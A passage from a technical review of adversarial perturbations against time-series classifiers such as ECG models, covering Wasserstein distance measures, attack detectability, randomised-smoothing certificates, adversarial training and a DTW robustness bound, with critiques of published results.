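σₜ is the standard deviation of five successive readings starting at t, and σₘₐₓ is the largest such value in the series. Changes are cheap on steep or jagged stretches and expensive on flat ones. In the example with the narrow peak, the allowance is zero over nearly all of the flat line, which rules out jitter there.

The same jitter has the same W1 on a flat baseline as on the side of a steep peak. W2 gives less weight to changes where the signal is high, whether or not it varies there, so it would assign a smaller distance to jitter on a high plateau, even though jitter is easy to see there.

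This may explain part of the dispute over frequencies. Fast changes could be hard to see in a noisy speech recording but obvious in a smooth heartbeat recording, so both sides could be right about some signals.

### Closeness to the original class

The measures so far compare an altered series with its own original. TSFool's camouflage coefficient asks instead whether the altered series still looks like a member of its class. If class i is the true class and class j is the one the network wrongly chooses, the coefficient is

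C = ( ‖x′ − mᵢ‖ / dᵢ ) / ( ‖x′ − mⱼ‖ / dⱼ )

where mᵢ is the average series of class i and dᵢ is the typical distance of its members from that average. A value below 1 means that the altered series is relatively closer to its true class. Any change is cheap if it keeps the series near the middle of that class, whatever its frequency.

Wang and colleagues report an average coefficient of 0.81 for TSFool over ten datasets, compared with 0.94 for the penalty attack, 0.99 for PGD and 1.08 for the fast gradient sign method. On ECG200, TSFool and the penalty attack made changes of the same average size, 4.41% of the data's range, but their coefficients were 0.63 and 0.95, so size can't explain the difference. TSFool selects which beats to alter, favoring those similar to a beat that lies deep inside its class but that the network already misclassifies. An attack can therefore get a low coefficient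 by choosing typical beats, even if it doesn't change them more gently. Wang and colleagues also compared the attacks with all of them applied to the selected beats, and report that their conclusions held.

The coefficient can rate a series as well camouflaged even when noise has visibly ruined it. Adding a lot of noise moves the series far from both class averages, and C then approaches dⱼ/dᵢ, which is below 1 if the true class is the more varied of the two. The coefficient also relies on an ordinary norm, so it doesn't depend on the order of the changes. It works best alongside a limit on the perturbation itself, which is how TSFool uses it.

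### What detectors find

A statistical detector may catch changes that a person misses. Kim and colleagues trained one on two properties of a series. Sample entropy measures how irregular the series is by checking how often stretches that match each other still match when each is extended by one reading. Detrended fluctuation analysis fits straight lines to short pieces of the series' running sum and measures how far the sum departs from those lines.

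The fluctuation measure should respond weakly to jitter, much as W1 does, because alternating changes almost cancel in a running sum. Sample entropy does not have this weakness. In Kim and colleagues' example, BIM raised sample entropy from 0.08 to 0.30, but the fluctuation measure only from 0.08 to 0.11.

The table gives the detector's accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50. Each cell lists results for attacks on a fully connected, a convolutional and a recurrent network, in that order.

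| Data | Fast gradient sign method | BIM | Trend-adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 68 / 56 / 50 | 62 / 56 / 50 | 52 / 52 / 54 |
| ECG5000 | 86 / 72 / 82 | 85 / 72 / 74 | 53 / 51 / 57 |
| ECGFiveDays | 82 / 96 / 96 | 83 / 78 / 59 | 56 / 70 / 56 |
| Average of 55 datasets | 88 / 87 / 85 | 87 / 81 / 78 | 62 / 64 / 61 |

The trend-adaptive attack is much harder to detect on average. When Kim and colleagues trained a detector on all three attacks together, 41% of the trend-adaptive examples still got past both the detector and the fully connected network, compared with 6% and 7% for the other two attacks. But on ECG200, the detector does little better than guessing even against the older attacks. ECG5000 would therefore be a better dataset for testing whether using the earth mover's distance makes attacks harder to detect.

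Nobody appears to have tested a detector on Wasserstein perturbations of a time series, but one result suggests that the perturbations might not hide well. A limit on W1 alone favours a tall upward spike next to a downward one. Kim and colleagues tested their detector against an attack that makes a few large changes of unrestricted height, and its accuracy was 85% to 95% on five datasets.

The evidence on smooth changes depends on the detector. Pialla and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to recognise each attack from examples. Its accuracy was highest for BIM (62.0%) and lowest for the smooth attack (54.5%). This order supports their case that smooth changes are harder to detect, but the detector was weak. Kim and colleagues' detector averaged 78% to 87% against BIM, though on different networks and fewer datasets, and nobody has reported how well it detects smooth changes.

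Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*. They measured a detector's error as 1 minus its F1 score, which combines the share of altered series it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Averaged over six datasets and four kinds of network, the error was 0.24 for a plain gradient attack, 0.64 for Pialla and colleagues' smooth attack, and 0.80 and 0.88 for two attacks designed with a detector in mind. The smooth attack was also the least effective of the four at fooling the classifier.

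An error of 0.64 is high, because a program that flagged every series would have an error of only 0.33 if half of them were altered. The detectors had learned from plain attacks and evidently missed most of the others. This shows that they generalise poorly to new kinds of change, but a detector trained on smooth examples might do better. Sokerin and colleagues also report the best settings they found for each attack, which favours the attacker.

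Detectors can also learn from unaltered data alone, as Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar show in *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*. They turn each series into an image of the differences between all pairs of its readings, where tampering leaves small local marks. Their method ranked above an earlier detector based on measures of chaos, which had reached 97% accuracy on its best datasets but failed to produce usable features on 13 of 85. On the two datasets they plotted, altered series also formed a separate group from series with random noise of the same strength. A program may therefore be able to distinguish a fast, low-W1 perturbation from ordinary noise even if a person mistakes one for the other.

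## Can a classifier be protected against changes bounded in this distance?

Wasserstein smoothing, a defence with a mathematical guarantee, suits single-channel signals well, but on heartbeats the guarantee covers only tiny changes. The other main defence, adversarial training, has no guarantee. It looked strong on images until better attacks appeared, and nobody seems to have tried it against Wasserstein attacks on time series.

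### Voting over noisy copies

Wasserstein smoothing is a form of randomised smoothing. The program adds fresh random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If an attacker changes the input slightly, the old and new distributions of noisy copies still overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. The guarantee depends only on the winning label's share of the vote and the size of the change, "regardless of the model's architecture" (*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, 2026). The certified radius is the size within which no change to the input can alter the winning label.

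For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every reading, the certified L2 radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the winning label's share and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A share of 97% gives a radius of about 1.9σ. More noise gives a larger radius as long as the network can still recognise the noisy copies. Recognising them usually requires training the network on noisy examples, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026).

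### Adding noise to the flows

In *Wasserstein Smoothing*, Levine and Feizi (2019) add noise to the flows of brightness between neighbouring pixels instead of to the pixels. A time series has one flow between each pair of neighbouring readings. If 0.02 units flow from reading 7 to reading 8, reading 7 falls by 0.02 and reading 8 rises by 0.02.

These flows equal the running sums, apart from their signs. So for balanced perturbations, an L1 guarantee for the flows is also a W1 guarantee for the signal, even if some readings are negative.

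The noise on each flow follows a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−√2·|z|/σ). An attacker who makes a change with W1 = ρ shifts the noise by a total of ρ across all the flows. This changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(√2ρ/σ). At worst, the correct label's score p falls by that factor while a rival's score rises by it, so the correct label still wins if

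p ≥ e^(2√2ρ/σ) · (1 − p)

Solving for the radius gives

ρ = σ / (2√2) · ln( p / (1 − p) )

The program can only estimate p from a sample. Even if 100 noisy copies all get the same label, p may be below 1, since a p of 0.97 would produce 100 matching labels about 5% of the time. The 95% lower bound on p is therefore about 0.97. At σ = 0.01, that bound certifies a radius of about 0.012.

The certified radius is very small under the running-sum formula. On a 96-reading beat, it covers alternating jitter up to a height of about 0.00026. Shifting the narrow peak described earlier (1, 3, 1) by one reading gives a W1 of 5, about 400 times the certified radius.

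*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) gives the tight L1 radius for Laplace noise, which is σ/√2 · ln( 1 / (2(1 − p)) ) in the notation used here. With the same 100 copies, this formula raises the radius from 0.012 to 0.020. Using 10,000 copies, all classified the same way, would raise it to 0.052 but take more computing time, which *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) already calls the main weakness of randomised smoothing.

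Noise on flows also distorts slowly varying features less. Suppose a network relies on the total of 20 neighbouring readings. Adding independent noise of variance σ² to each reading gives that total a variance of 20σ². If the same noise is added to the flows instead, flows within the block leave the total unchanged, and only the two flows across its edges affect it, so the variance is 2σ².

Levine and Feizi make the same argument for image patches, and their results support it. On MNIST, the best median certified radius was 0.0132 with noise added to the flows and 0.0062 with noise added to the pixels. A radius of 0.0132 corresponds to moving 1.3% of the image's brightness by one pixel. On CIFAR-10, the best median was only 0.00022, at an accuracy of 77.6%.

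Flows can only move mass, so the guarantee doesn't cover a perturbation that changes the signal's total, such as a single added spike. Adding a noisy flow off the end of the signal would cover such perturbations, but it would also bring back the running-sum formula's bias against early spikes.

### Ordinary certificates also cover W1

Under the running-sum formula, certified defences based on Euclidean (L2) distance also protect against Wasserstein attacks, although Wang and colleagues call them "not applicable". Moving one unit across one gap gives a W1 distance of 1 and changes two readings by 1 each, for an L2 norm of √2. Combining flows can't raise the ratio of L2 norm to W1 distance above √2. An L2 radius of R therefore guarantees a W1 radius of at least R/√2, even for unbalanced perturbations.

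The resulting guarantee is competitive with that of flow noise. Flow noise with σ = 0.01 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.014 to each reading. Gaussian noise of that size certifies a W1 radius of 0.019 when 100 noisy copies all receive the same label. For flow noise, the radius is 0.012 under the condition Wang and colleagues use and 0.020 under the tighter formula. Flow noise should still be easier to tolerate for a network that relies on slow features, and its lead under the tighter formula grows with the number of copies. But Gaussian smoothing would have been a useful baseline, and researchers already use randomised smoothing on time-series classifiers, for example in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024).

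Certificates that track a range of possible values for each input work much less well for this distance. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) point out in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* that even a small Wasserstein ball can let any single pixel reach its minimum or maximum, so the ranges rule out almost nothing. On a heartbeat, a W1 limit of ρ lets any one reading change by ρ. A method based on ranges must then allow all 96 readings to change by ρ at once, which includes raising one half of the heartbeat by ρ and lowering the other half by ρ, a perturbation with a W1 of 2,304ρ.

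### Results on heartbeats

Wang and colleagues tested Wasserstein smoothing on ECGs with σ = 0.01, averaging the network's scores over 100 noisy copies. They report certified accuracy, the share of unaltered test beats that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. It was 100% for radii below 0.01, then fell, and stopped falling once the radius passed 0.1.

The 100% is surprising because certified accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, and the unsmoothed networks misclassify some beats in every dataset. Noise this weak is unlikely to correct all of those errors. The calculation may have included only beats that the network already classified correctly.

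The levelling off beyond 0.1 is also suspicious, unless certified accuracy had reached zero by then. At σ = 0.01, certifying a radius of 0.1 with the paper's condition requires odds p/(1 − p) of about two trillion to one. Establishing this with 95% confidence would take nearly six trillion noisy copies, all with the same label.

More likely, the program put the sampled score directly into the condition. Wang and colleagues don't mention a confidence bound. If the sampled score is exactly 1, the right-hand side of the condition is zero and the beat passes at every radius, even one large enough to include beats from another class.

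In theory, a network's softmax scores are always below 1, but computers round them. In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for neural networks, the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸. That score certifies a radius of 0.059, so any beat certified beyond that radius must have a score rounded to exactly 1. (In 64-bit arithmetic, the limit would be 0.13.) Wang and colleagues report a maximum certified radius of 0.06, which may be this rounding limit. A plateau above zero would then count the beats on which the network is most confident, rather than those proved safe. If each copy counted as one vote and the confidence bound were 95%, their condition could not certify any beat beyond a radius of 0.012.

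Levine and Feizi avoid this problem by using 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 10,000 to compute a lower bound on its score with 95% confidence.

A separate experiment tested whether smoothing corrects the classification of beats that Wasserstein PGD had caused the network to misclassify. Without smoothing, accuracy on these beats was zero because only misclassified beats were included. With σ = 0.1, smoothing corrected some of them when the reported Wasserstein distance was small. The gain shrank as the distance grew and stayed flat beyond 0.06. For attacks with an L∞ limit of 0.2, the gain was very small at every distance.

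The theorem implies that smoothing should have done better if the reported distances were running-sum distances. At σ = 0.1, any beat with a smoothed score of at least 0.845 is safe from every balanced change with a W1 of up to 0.06. Poor recovery at that distance means either that noise lowered most of the original scores below 0.845 or the altered beats were outside the guarantee. The second explanation is plausible because, as noted earlier, the paper's distances look too small for the running-sum formula. If the program limited the value-distribution distance instead, the attack and the defence used different measures.

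The attack also targeted the network without smoothing, so the recovery rates may be too high. Levine and Feizi instead attacked the smoothed classifier, estimating its gradient from 128 noisy copies of the input at each step.

Wang and colleagues conclude that time series need their own smoothing method because this one was designed for images. But for a single-channel signal, the flows match the distance exactly. It would be easier to start by adding a confidence bound, using the tighter formula and keeping to one distance throughout than by designing a new method.

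### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training uses an attack to alter the training inputs and trains the network to label them correctly. Wong and colleagues did this with projected Sinkhorn and raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 3% to 76% at a radius of 0.1, but accuracy on clean images fell from 94.7% to 80.7%. Another network, trained to be provably robust to L∞ changes and not on Wasserstein examples, kept 61% accuracy under the same attack, though its accuracy on clean images was only 66%.

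Stronger attacks removed most of this apparent protection. Wu and colleagues attacked the networks that Wong and colleagues had trained, then trained their own on examples generated by the Frank-Wolfe attack. The table gives the lowest accuracy, in per cent, under each type of attack.

| Network | Clean images | Radius | Projected Sinkhorn | Stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Wong and colleagues | 97.3 | 0.1 | 93.8 | 1.1 |
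| MNIST, Wu and colleagues | 95.8 | 0.1 | 94.5 | 92.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues | 81.7 | 0.005 | 81.0 | 41.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues | 82.6 | 0.005 | 80.1 | 56.8 |

The CIFAR-10 network lost half its accuracy at a twentieth of the radius where it had seemed to keep 76%. The MNIST result is worse, because a network with no adversarial training kept 63.4% accuracy at the same radius. Wu and colleagues think the trained network overfitted to the weak attack. Their own MNIST network still had 59.7% accuracy at a radius of 0.5, so adversarial training can work when the attack is accurate, although a stronger attack could lower these figures too.

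Hu and colleagues found a similar weakness when their attack cut the trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 82% to 20% at one medium radius. They also tested whether training on their Wasserstein attack protects against everyday changes. It clearly helped with blurred CIFAR-10 photographs, raising accuracy from 35.1% to 69.5% at the mildest blur, but it hardly helped with shifted images. When they moved MNIST digits by 20% of the image's width, accuracy was 48.3% with ordinary training and 49.3% with Wasserstein training. On shifted CIFAR-10 photographs, the Wasserstein-trained network did worse than the ordinary one.

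Under a limit on W1 alone, an accurate attack will mostly produce neighbouring spikes and jitter, so a network trained on its output may learn little about delays. This matters for heartbeats because a main argument for using W1 is that it tolerates small delays.

The closest work on time series is *Deep learning for time series classification* (2020), which tried adversarial training with an ordinary iterative attack. A Wasserstein version should take less computation for single-channel signals than for images, because shrinking the running sums could replace the projected Sinkhorn method used for images.

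### A certificate for time warping

In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first robustness guarantee in DTW distance. It applies to anomaly detectors, which raise an alarm when the score for a stretch of signal passes a threshold. They add Gaussian noise to 1,000 copies of the signal and take the median score rather than the average, which a few extreme values could distort. This gives an ordinary L2 radius r, which they convert into a DTW radius.

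The conversion uses an envelope around the original series, made of the highest and lowest values within a few time steps of each reading. Warping can match an altered reading to any value within those few steps, so only the parts of the altered series outside the envelope are certain to add to the DTW distance. Let Δᵢ be the distance from reading i to the further edge of the envelope, M the largest Δᵢ and R the L2 norm of them all. A series can be as far as R from the original without leaving the envelope, so the method certifies nothing unless r is greater than R. When it is, the published radius is

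e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M

This formula appears to be wrong. It is correct if the altered series leaves the envelope at only one reading, but an attacker can spread the excess over all of them, and then the argument supports only a radius of r − R. For example, if a series has 50 readings that alternate between 0 and 0.1, and r = 0.8, the formula gives a DTW radius of 0.287. An attacker can swap the highs and lows and push each one 0.0132 beyond the envelope. The new series is just over 0.8 away in L2, where the guarantee no longer holds, but its DTW distance is only 0.185, below the claimed 0.287. The safe radius, r − R, is 0.093.

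The published average radii, from 0.011 to 0.351, are therefore probably too large. The share of inputs with a radius above zero is unaffected, because both formulas are positive exactly when r is greater than R. That share ranges from 11% to nearly 100%, depending on the dataset and detector.

Liu and colleagues also attacked one detector with a DTW limit of 1.0, well beyond its average certified radius. On one dataset, its F1 score was 0.084 without a defence, 0.761 with a norm-certified defence and 0.948 with theirs. The choice of distance can't explain the difference between the two defences, since converting a radius from L2 to DTW doesn't change the detector's decisions. The median and an added denoising step are more likely causes.

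They leave classification to future work, but the same conversion would apply to a smoothed heartbeat classifier. For the 1, 3, 1 peak, the table gives the standard deviation of the noise on each reading that would certify the prediction against a one-reading delay, if the classifier gives 100 noisy copies the same label.

| Certificate | Radius it must reach | Noise per reading |
|---|---|---|
| L2, Gaussian noise | L2 of 3.16 | 1.7 |
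| DTW, through the envelope | L2 above 3.74 | More than 2.0 |
| W1, tighter formula | W1 of 5 | 3.5 |
| W1, condition used on ECGs | W1 of 5 | 5.7 |

The peak is only 3 units high, so noise at any of these levels would make it hard to find. Certifying the delay through W1 takes the most noise per reading, although flow noise distorts slower features less. A classifier that must withstand delays might do better to average its scores over shifted copies of the beat instead of noisy ones.
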